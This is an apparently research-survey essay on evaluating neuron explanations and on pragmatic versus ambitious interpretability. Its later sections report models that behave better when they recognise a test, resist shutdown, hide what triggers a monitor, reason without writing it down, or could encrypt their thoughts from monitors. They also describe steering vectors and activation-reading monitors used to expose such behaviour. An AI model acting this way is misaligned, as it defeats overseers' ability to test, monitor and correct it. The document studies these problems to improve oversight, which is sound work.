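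The descriptions had an average precision of 0.64 and an average recall of 0.50, so the neurons did not fire on about a third of the examples that fit their descriptions, and about half of their firings were on something else. The neuron described as "years, specifically four-digit years" fired on 1959 but not on 2003 in the test sentences, and it also fired in a sentence about revamping a website. Among these 300 descriptions, those with higher simulation scores were no more accurate.

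The audit counted any activation above zero as a firing, so a weak response to an unrelated word lowered recall as much as a strong one. This was strict, since OpenAI had claimed only that its best descriptions accounted for most of a neuron's strongest activations. The low precision is harder to excuse, because it means that the neurons often didn't respond to the thing described.

Huang, Geiger and colleagues explain how simulation scoring can miss errors in a description. Suppose a neuron fires only on 2000, but its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". The description is scored on the five excerpts that activate the neuron most strongly, which all contain 2000, and on five random excerpts. If one excerpt in a thousand contains 2001, the chance that any of the five random ones does is about 0.5%. The description will almost certainly get a perfect score, although it is wrong about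 half of what it covers. EleutherAI, a research group that develops such scores, gives the example of a feature that fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word stop" is too broad, but simulation scoring tends to favour broad descriptions.

The second part of the audit tested whether the neurons have the effects their descriptions suggest. If a neuron represents years, an interchange intervention on it should change what the model does with a year. For example, given "The year after 2023 is", we could replace the neuron's activation with its activation on "The year after 2000 is", and see whether the model answers 2001. Huang, Geiger and colleagues ran such tests on numbers, verbs, time expressions and places. In one, the model had to name the capital of a country, and in another, it had to use the right tense of a verb.

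The experiment replaced groups of neurons chosen by their descriptions, at random, or by how closely their activations tracked the concept in the test sentences. Groups chosen by description did about as well as random ones, except on numbers, where they did somewhat better. Groups chosen by activation did far better than either. Replacing a single neuron never changed the model's behaviour.

The descriptions may still be accurate about when a neuron fires. If hundreds of neurons together represent the year, changing one of them may have no visible effect, and OpenAI had stated that its method didn't cover effects on later layers. But someone who wants to edit a model's knowledge of years needs to know which neurons to change, and the descriptions were barely better than a random list for finding them. Some newer tests do measure effects. *Circuit Insights* (2025) describes one that amplifies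 or removes a feature and has a language model judge whether the described concept becomes more or less common in the output.

### Which metrics notice a wrong description

In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) apply two tests to 18 formulas that researchers have used to measure how well a description fits a neuron. Both tests start with a good description and a list of the inputs it covers. The missing labels test randomly removes half of these inputs from the list, which makes the description too narrow. The extra labels test adds the same number of random inputs, which makes it too broad. Either change should lower the score.

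We can try the same changes on the year neuron. The narrow version covers a random half of the years, and the broad version covers all 1,000 years and 1,000 other tokens chosen at random.

| Metric | Years | Half of the years | Years and random tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement (accuracy) | 99.68% | 99.65% | 99.58% |
| Precision | 80% | 80% | 40% |
| Recall | 21% | 11% | 21% |
| F1 score | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
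| Intersection over union | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Correlation | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.29 |

The missing years don't affect precision, and the random tokens don't affect recall. Accuracy hardly changes in either case, because 996,000 of the million tokens are neither years nor firings. The last three metrics fall clearly in both cases. The F1 score combines precision and recall, and intersection over union divides the 800 firings on years by the 4,000 tokens that are years, firings or both.

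Oikarinen and colleagues found the same pattern in real image and language models. To pass a test, a metric had to fall by at least a thousandth of its range for more than 90% of neurons. Accuracy failed both tests, and recall did not respond to the extra inputs. Five metrics passed: correlation, F1, intersection over union, cosine similarity, and the area under the precision-recall curve. Metrics failed mostly on rare concepts. When a neuron fired on more than 10% of inputs, every metric except recall could detect overly broad descriptions.

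Correlation passes only if the test inputs are a fair sample. When half of the inputs strongly activated the neuron, as in OpenAI's test, correlation detected the extra inputs for only 60% of neurons. Oversampling such inputs makes correlation behave more like recall, which is probably why descriptions with very high simulation scores did so badly in the 2023 audit. At the extreme, showing people only the strongest examples measures only recall, so "animals" would fit a neuron that fires on pets as well as "pets" does.

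Oikarinen and colleagues regard passing as necessary but not sufficient. A metric that passes can still give a misleading value if the sample is too small. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, work out how large the error can be. If someone compares $|C|$ candidate descriptions on $n$ independent inputs, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ every measured accuracy is within

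$$r=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2|C|/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of its true value. For 1,000 candidates, 10,000 tokens and a 5% risk of error, $r$ is 2.3 percentage points. This looks precise, but for the year neuron the accuracies of "years" and "never fires" differ by only 0.06 points, so the guarantee can't distinguish them.

Intersection over union would distinguish them even when the concept is so rare that faster-converging metrics fail, but it needs far more data. Only tokens that are years or firings count towards its $n$, and 10,000 tokens contain about 40 of these, which gives a margin of 0.36 for a quantity whose true value is 0.2. Reducing the margin to 0.02 would take about 3.3 million tokens.

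Yan and colleagues also propose giving each neuron a set of candidate descriptions instead of one. They resample the test data 100 times and pick the best description each time. They then add the descriptions picked most often to the set until it accounts for 95 of the 100 rounds. From this they can calculate a minimum probability that the set contains the right description, assuming that the right description is on the original list and fits better than every other by a known margin. If a neuron fires on years, prices and the word "revamp", the list may not contain a simple concept that describes it correctly, in which case the guarantee doesn't apply.

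### Why descriptions of parts do not add up

We couldn't work out a network's output from descriptions of when each neuron fires, even if they were all accurate. For example, suppose two neurons both respond to years. Each unit of the first neuron's activation raises the score of "war" as the next word by 2, and each unit of the second's lowers it by 3. If their activations on 1945 are 3 and 1, the total effect is 6 − 3 = 3. If their activations on 1946 are 1 and 3, it is 2 − 9 = −7. The neurons make "war" more likely after 1945 and less likely after 1946, yet "this neuron responds to years" is true of both neurons in both cases. The prediction depends on how strongly each neuron activates and on its output weights, which the descriptions omit.

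In *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) tried to run part of a model from descriptions alone. They replaced one block of neurons in a Pythia model with a transcoder, a substitute block with 32,768 features, only 32 of which are active at any token. A language model described each feature in a sentence. The eight-billion-weight Llama 3 then used these sentences to predict how active each feature should be. Paulo and Belrose ran the rest of the Pythia model on these predictions.

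With feature activations predicted from the descriptions, the model did about as badly as with the transcoder's output set to zero. It predicted text no better than it had after 10 to 15% of its training. The descriptions weren't responsible for all of the damage, because using the transcoder with its real activations had already set the model back to about 25% of its training. The descriptions were also tested on less than a full explanation would be. They only had to predict when each feature was active, while the transcoder's own output weights still determined the feature's effect.

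The main problem was false alarms. Llama correctly recognised inactive features only about 80% of the time, which means about 6,500 false activations across the 32,736 inactive features, compared with 32 real ones. Descriptions that were 99% reliable would be very good for someone studying one feature, but using them for all the features would still add about 327 false activations. To keep the false activations below the real ones, Llama would have to be right more than 99.9% of the time.

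Paulo and Belrose reduced the false alarms by rescaling the predictions so that each feature was active about as often as it should be, but this also removed many correct activations. With a better-fitted rescaling, the model performed better than it did with the output set to zero, so the descriptions contained some useful information. A more capable simulator or longer descriptions would probably help further. Paulo and Belrose suggest writing descriptions that contrast each feature with very similar ones, because descriptions fail mostly by being too broad.

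### Whether code escapes the problem

Huang, Geiger and colleagues considered using a more precise fragment of English, but noted that readers would need training to understand it, in which case a programming language might be better. But programs contain ordinary words too. A function called `is_subject` seems clear largely because we know what a subject is.

*Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, a post by Wentworth, argues that labelled variables don't by themselves make a model easier to understand than a neural network. In a standard example, the season affects both rain and the use of a sprinkler, either of which can make the pavement wet, and a wet pavement is slippery. The diagram seems easy to interpret, but the mathematics doesn't use the labels. If they were replaced with random strings, the model would make the same calculations, and nobody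 could tell that it was about pavements. The same structure could describe how the season affects room temperature and exercise, and how these affect sleep. On this view, a variable labelled "tree" is no better understood than an unlabelled neuron until someone has checked that it tracks trees.

One commenter replied that a model's size affects how easy it is to interpret. If a problem takes five unlabelled parameters in a probabilistic model and 5,000 in a neural network, the commenter argued, the probabilistic model is surely easier to interpret, but people could understand neither if the counts were a trillion and a quadrillion. This is a reasonable argument for small models, but it doesn't address Wentworth's point about labels, which seems correct. That point also applies to the copying program that researchers decompiled from a transformer, because the program's variables have names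 such as `previous` and `fetched` only because a person chose them.

Renaming `fetched` to `v4` would make that program harder to read, but it would still copy the same lists and match the network equally often. The sentence "this neuron responds to years" has nothing comparable behind the word "years". A program might define the same idea like this:

```
def is_year(word):
    return (len(word) == 4 and word.isdecimal()
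            and 1000 <= int(word) <= 2099)
```

Anyone can run this function and find that it accepts 1959, rejects '99, and also accepts the 1500 in "1500 metres". Renaming it `f17` doesn't change its outputs.

The function separates two questions that the sentence combines. A computer can check whether `f17` matches the neuron by running both on a million words and counting the differences. People still have to judge whether `f17` deserves the name `is_year`, but they can now disagree about the name without disagreeing about the prediction. With only the sentence, a simulator that rejects '99 and one that accepts it are testing different claims, and a low score might result from either the description or how the simulator interpreted it.

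In *Semantic Regexes*, Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025) designed a language between prose and code. Its patterns can match an exact string, any form of a word, or anything in a category of meaning, and they can be combined or restricted to a context. For example, a long description of a feature that responds to "54" as a year, time or number became a pattern that matches the string "54". The patterns had a median length of 41 characters, compared with 55 and 139 for two kinds of prose description, and overall they fit the features about as well. A computer can check an exact string, but a reader still has to decide whether "salmon" belongs to a category such as "colour". The notation does show where that judgement is needed.

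Code can hide the same gap, as when the Python functions for attention heads call a trained parser. `is_year` is also an incomplete account of a neuron because it returns only true or false, which leaves out how strongly the neuron fires and what it adds to the residual stream. A fuller program would have to return a number and multiply it by the neuron's output weights. We could then test the program by replacing the neuron with it.

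## Purposes for which a partial explanation is enough

Language models often have to distinguish hostile requests from innocent ones, but hostility has no formal definition. "How do I kill this process?" is a harmless question about computers, while "Nice house you have there" can be a threat. People learn the word "hostile" from examples, and they disagree about whether it covers sarcasm, jokes between friends and threats in stories. A programmer writing `is_year` could decide whether '99 counts as a year, but one writing `is_hostile` would have to settle countless cases in advance or have the function call another language model, which would also need explaining.

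Suppose the network adds up 4,096 activations with fixed weights and treats a request as hostile if the total is above 0.7. This rule is exact and anyone can run it, but it only copies part of the weights file, and the activations still need explaining. The word "hostile" is vaguer but more informative, because a reader can use it to guess how the model will treat requests nobody has tried. Replacing the word with a short program, such as a list of forbidden phrases, would make the explanation exact but incorrect.

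This is a good reason not to demand a specification of everything a language model computes. The word is still not a complete explanation, since the model may divide requests differently from how any person would. But researchers can measure the error rate without defining the word. They can ask several people to label 1,000 requests, keep those on which the people agree, and count how often the model treats a request differently from its label.

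Whether a partial explanation is sufficient depends on the question it answers. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, treat a scientific explanation as an answer to a "why" question. Suppose a model refuses to tell a photographer how to shoot a bride at sunset. The photographer may only need to know that the model took "shoot" as a threat. A developer who wants to prevent such refusals needs to know what to change inside the model and what else that change would affect. A regulator who asks whether the model could ever help a real attacker needs an answer that covers every possible request.

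### Four purposes and what they require

We may be able to predict a model's behaviour without knowing anything about its insides, as long as the new inputs resemble those already tested. If a model refuses 980 of 1,000 randomly chosen hostile requests, it will probably refuse between 97% and 99% of others from the same source. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare such predictions to an oracle's prophecies, which we believe because of the oracle's track record, not any reasons it gives. A one-line description can work equally well. "It finds the second-largest number" correctly predicts the answers of ARC's 432-weight network on 95.3% of random lists. Simon and colleagues think a theory of training should similarly favour accurate average-case predictions over worst-case guarantees.

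Changing one behaviour requires something inside the network that controls it and leaves most other behaviour alone. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a case from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had unexpectedly scored 0% for misbehaviour on Anthropic's existing tests, because it had become much better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action when it did. Lindsey's team therefore took two contrasting prompts and derived a steering vector from them, a list of numbers $v$ that represents the difference in the model's activations. During the tests, they subtracted a multiple of it from the activations $h$:

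$$h'=h-\alpha v$$

The model then misbehaved about 8% of the time. The researchers had a very incomplete understanding of Sonnet, and a vector from a single pair of prompts worked better than more elaborate tools.

The model's true rate of misbehaviour could be higher than 8%, because the vector only partly suppressed the recognition of tests. It could also be lower, because subtracting a vector may disturb a model in other ways, and a confused model may misbehave more. Nanda, Engels and colleagues call this a core difficulty in their account. Subtracting random vectors of the same length would show how much misbehaviour comes from the disturbance alone. A researcher can therefore change a behaviour without knowing the algorithm, but still needs to check for side effects.

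Detecting a particular failure requires only a signal that reliably accompanies it. Neel Nanda, who leads DeepMind's interpretability team, described himself in an 80,000 Hours interview as a convert to probes, which are small models that predict a property of the input from a network's activations. Suppose 100 of a million requests are attempts to plan an attack, and a probe catches 90% of them but raises a false alarm on 1% of the other requests. It will raise 90 correct alarms and 9,999 false ones. Fewer than 1% of the alarms are correct, but a second, slower check needs to cover only about 10,000 requests instead of a million.

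Such a signal can miss a failure that takes a new form. Nanda and colleagues imagine a lie detector that catches a model only when it writes "I should lie now". It would do very well on a test set of such cases but miss strategic deception. A more interpretable signal also isn't always more reliable. Nanda and colleagues had expected probes built on the readable features of sparse autoencoders to work better on unfamiliar data, but found that by and large they didn't.

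Showing that a failure never occurs is much harder. If a model handles 10,000 random requests without a failure, we can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than about three in 10,000. A service that receives a million such requests a day could still have about 300 failures a day. The result also doesn't apply to requests unlike those in the sample. For example, the model might behave differently when a request contains a particular phrase that nobody thought to test. To rule this out, we also need an argument about what the network can do on untested requests.

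### Whether only "never" requires the whole network

Some proofs that a failure never occurs require little explanation of the network, even though proving "never" seems to be the only purpose that could require a full one. The hand-built network that compares two pairs of numbers ends by replacing negative results with zero, so its output is never negative, whatever the earlier layers do. A developer can prevent a language model from ever printing a certain token by setting that token's probability to zero at every step. Researchers can test the transformers that output the largest of four numbers on every input without understanding how they work.

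These proofs are easy because a single step controls every route to the failure, or because there are few enough inputs to check them all. Neither is true of "never helps an attacker", since help can be worded in any way and there are far too many possible requests to check. An argument for it would have to cover every part of the network that could contribute to such an answer, but it wouldn't have to describe each part exactly. The verifiers for compact proofs use worst-case bounds for parts that haven't been explained, and the guarantee still holds as long as no part is left out.

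The other three purposes can also require an account of the whole network if they allow no exceptions. Removing hazardous knowledge changes one behaviour, but a developer who wants it gone completely has to rule out every other route to the same facts. A monitor that must catch every attack needs a proof that it never misses one. A commenter on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, an essay from late 2025, argues more generally that answering even one question about a network perfectly requires showing that no hidden structure anywhere in it invalidates the answer.

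Whether a partial explanation is enough depends on whether we can tolerate exceptions, and the purpose is only a rough guide to that. Someone who can accept a known error rate can often work with a partial explanation, but otherwise they have to account for every way an error could arise.

### Which explanations are mechanistic

Ayonrinde and Jaburi ask what kind of explanation researchers should look for. They define mechanistic interpretability as producing explanations that are model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable. These terms draw on the philosophy of science, and each rules out some explanations that people might otherwise accept.

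| Term | What the explanation has to do | Example of what it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Model-level | Describe the network itself | An account of the surrounding application, such as the search tool it calls |
| Ontic | Refer to things that really exist in the network | A story that satisfies its audience but matches nothing inside |
| Causal-mechanistic | Give the steps by which causes lead to the output | "Refusals are more common in long conversations" |
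| Falsifiable | Make a claim that an experiment could contradict | "The model does whatever its training favoured" |

By this standard, a probe's success doesn't explain the failure, because the probe may track something that only accompanies it. Steering comes closer because it intervenes on the activations, but finding a steering vector isn't enough to identify the steps between the activations and the behaviour.

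Ayonrinde and Jaburi also define how well an explanation fits a network. Suppose an explanation $E$ gives the values $s_i$ at layer $i$, and the network's real activations are $x_i$. Then $E$ is explanatorily faithful over a set of data $D$ to the extent that $s_i$ matches $x_i$ at every layer for inputs in $D$. If only the outputs match, the explanation is behaviourally faithful, which they don't consider enough. They want an explanation to be "runnable", meaning pseudocode detailed enough that somebody could imagine turning it into working code.

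The definition restricts the kind of explanation but not how much of the network it must cover. The 12-node circuit that closes Python strings seems to meet all four conditions, although it leaves out everything else the network does. Someone can therefore accept the definition and still be content with a partial explanation. Because the definition mentions $D$, an explanation can also be faithful on some inputs and not on others.

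Two of their other claims are more doubtful. They argue that a network has one ideal explanation, the "ur-explanation", and that other explanations are faithful to the extent that they match it. Without a rule for choosing among interpretations, this is hard to reconcile with the 45,543 that researchers counted for the tiny XOR network. They also propose a Principle of Explanatory Optimism, the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms of networks that generalise. They think mechanistic interpretability is intractable if the conjecture is false. They accept that networks may also memorise answers or rely on collections of faulty rules of thumb. If a model recognises hostility through thousands of small associations, there may be no algorithm for a person to understand, even though "hostile" remains a useful description.

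### Pragmatic and ambitious interpretability

Much of what DeepMind's interpretability team now does falls outside this definition. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* says that its approach is not really mechanistic interpretability, but that whether it qualifies is the wrong question. Nanda and colleagues care instead about whether their work helps make advanced AI go well, preferably within about ten years.

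They give two main reasons for the change. Models now behave in ways worth investigating directly, such as recognising tests or resisting shutdown, and progress towards complete reverse-engineering has disappointed them. Most existing techniques struggle with large models that use tools and reason at length. Ablations are hard to interpret because other parts of a network may compensate. Tools that split activations into features still leave substantial errors, which show no sign of disappearing.

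In their 2024 work on sparse autoencoders, Nanda and colleagues measured progress by how accurately the features rebuilt a layer's activations, but they had no way to tell how much accuracy was enough for any purpose. They learned from this and now choose a "proxy task", something measurable on today's models that would count as progress towards the real goal, and try the simplest methods first. For example, they might try to find a goal that other researchers have secretly trained into a model, which tests understanding without requiring an explanation of the rest of the model. They don't want ambitious work to stop, but they consider it one bet among several and think it should be judged by the same kind of practical results.

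*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, by one of the researchers who worked on the sparse transformers, defends the goal of fully understanding how networks work. It compares other methods to finding a bug by printing a few values at a time, which gives a little information but may produce a misleading overall picture. Full understanding is more like using a debugger, which shows the programmer everything at once, including mistaken assumptions they didn't know they were making. The essay also argues that future AI systems may differ greatly from current ones, and that someone who steers a model without knowing why the steering works can't tell when it will fail, just as someone who fixes software by changing settings until it works can't tell when it will break again.

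The essay also argues that ambitious work can get feedback. Researchers can replace activations with those predicted from an explanation, or apply causal scrubbing, and measure how much worse the network performs. Every existing method scores zero on the strongest tests the author can think of, so researchers have to use weaker ones for now, but the author sees progress on these. A well-known 2022 circuit for the indirect object task contained more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, and left out the blocks of neurons. In the sparse transformers, about half a dozen channels and neurons explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity. The author acknowledges that this comparison somewhat favours the newer work, which used networks trained to be easy to interpret. The author would next like a fully interpretable version of GPT-1, and accepts that complete understanding may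 turn out to be impossible.

The main question is whether methods that work for unknown reasons will keep working. One commenter on the essay points out that if developers train a model against a warning signal, the model may learn to hide whatever triggers it. Understanding the model might let them correct the cause instead. Another commenter worries that a model could in effect encrypt its thoughts so that a monitor couldn't read them. On the other side, the commenter who wrote about hidden structure doubts that any person could hold enough detail in mind to understand a whole model. This commenter also asks how the ambitious side would still differ from the pragmatic side if it settled for good but imperfect arguments.

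The Sonnet case partly supports both sides. A crude intervention exposed a serious problem that the ordinary tests had missed, which is a success for the pragmatic approach. But the case also began with a test that had stopped working without warning, and nobody can say when the steering vector will stop working too. In practice, both groups can continue their work. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimated that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers worked on pragmatic interpretability, and Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering* estimated 100 to 200 for reverse engineering.

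Newer results have made the ambitious goal look less remote. Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) that most single neurons in modern language models are understandable. In a preliminary audit of the model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata's group at Goodfire split each neuron's activity into a positive half and a negative half and looked at what causes each. About 90% of these halves had one main job, 7% had two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remained unexplained. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, by its most generous measure. Cammarata warns that the new percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations the researchers include.

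Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) report in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that neurons are sparse, predictable and easy to describe briefly. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) cites their finding that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in one type of model raised its loss by only 2.9%. This is encouraging for explaining typical behaviour. But testingthewaters also recalls that early researchers hoped to anticipate harmful behaviour before anybody had seen it, including in models not yet built. Average loss is weak evidence that an explanation could do this, because rare behaviour hardly affects it. Listing what each neuron does also leaves out how the neurons combine.

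### Anthropic's priorities in December 2026

Anthropic was once the most prominent supporter of complete explanation. Its chief executive, Amodei, had described the aim as something like a highly accurate MRI that would "fully reveal the inner workings of an AI model". In December 2026, Lindsey announced that the interpretability team was turning towards nearer-term safety work, and wrote that completely explaining a model's mechanisms had proven difficult.

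Besides the need to investigate misbehaviour, Lindsey cites the need for better monitoring. Developers mostly monitor models by reading their outputs and written reasoning, which works less well if a model can solve problems without writing its reasoning down. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better at solving problems this way than earlier Claude models. OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey's team therefore wants to inspect activations directly. It reports that translating activations into text is proving tractable, and that inspecting them can already help to find problems that reading outputs might miss.

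The team still does basic science, but it now also studies models at several levels of abstraction instead of always trying to split them into their smallest parts. This is a reasonable choice for noticing failures. An investigator can use the knowledge of whether a model recognised a test without knowing how it did so.

### How tools turn activations into text

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe one such tool. It consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives an activation, here the whole list of numbers in the residual stream at one token, and writes a description of it. The reconstructor receives only the description and tries to recover the original numbers:

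$$h\ \xrightarrow{\ \text{verbaliser}\ }\ \text{text}\ \xrightarrow{\ \text{reconstructor}\ }\ \hat h$$

Training rewards the pair when the reconstruction $\hat h$ is close to the activation $h$. It doesn't require correct descriptions, which nobody has. The idea is that the reconstructor couldn't recover the activation unless the text contained information about it.

But the text can't contain everything. A list of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each takes up 65,536 bits, while 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 can carry at most about 1,560 bits. The text may also omit what an investigator is looking for. Suppose an activation has two numbers, 10 for the topic of the conversation and 1 for a suspicion that the conversation is a test. A description that covers only the topic might lead the reconstructor to return 10 and 0. This reconstruction misses the suspicion but is 99% accurate by squared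 error, because its error is 1, compared with 101 for returning two zeros.

What the text does include may also be misleading. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the training doesn't explicitly reward descriptions for being readable or faithful. The two models learn together, so they could come to use an ordinary phrase as a private signal for something else. Anthropic describes the method to the public as training Claude "to translate its thoughts into human-readable text", which is more than this kind of training can guarantee.

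Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the descriptions in several ways. In quantitative tests on Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6, the descriptions became more informative during training for all three models. For example, they revealed a user's gender or occupation when the context implied it. The descriptions therefore contain real information, but a person could often infer the same facts from the conversation, so the tests are weaker evidence about hidden reasoning.

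Before Anthropic released Opus 4.6, the tool also found cases in which the model apparently took a situation for a test but didn't write this down. The researchers followed up these cases with other interpretability methods and by varying the prompts. This gives better evidence because it lets them check the tool's description. If the description is right, removing the signs of a test from the prompt should change it, and perhaps the behaviour too.

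In a further check, AI agents investigated a model that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave, so the researchers knew what was wrong with it and could tell whether an agent had found it. Agents with the tool did better than those with the comparison methods, and could succeed even without seeing the model's training data. But an agent can follow up ten descriptions, discard nine and still succeed, so the result measures how useful the tool is for an investigation, not how often its descriptions are true.

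The Jacobian lens is a simpler approach that produces a list of words instead of sentences. It uses tables that record how a small change in each activation affects the model's later numbers, averaged over many positions in text. A few unusual positions can ruin the average. If raising an activation by 1 raises the score of "Paris" by 2 at nine positions and lowers it by 28 at a tenth, the average effect is −1, which has the wrong sign. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, group similar activations, compute a separate table for each group, and use learned weights to reduce the influence of groups that produce poor results. They also filter the final list, because the lens can display words that have nothing to do with the model's reasoning. In their preliminary tests, the new version found the intermediate concepts in that reasoning more reliably.

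None of these checks replaces a comparison with a network that has nothing to explain. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis of the time found brain regions that seemed to respond to human emotions. Méloux and colleagues argue that interpretability has similar problems, because several popular methods produce plausible explanations even of networks with random weights. They recommend testing every explanation against stated alternatives and reporting its uncertainty. An obvious test for a tool that writes text would be to train it on the activations of an untrained network. Those activations still contain information about the input, so the descriptions might be fluent and the reconstructions good even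 though the network has no reasoning to describe.

Lindsey's team says that its methods are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. They can still be useful as an additional one. Suppose that reading a model's written reasoning catches 80 of 100 failures, and a monitor that reads activations catches half of the other 20. Adding the second monitor halves the number of missed failures, from 20 to 10. More could be missed if the reasoning that the model leaves out of its writing is also the kind that the second monitor describes badly.
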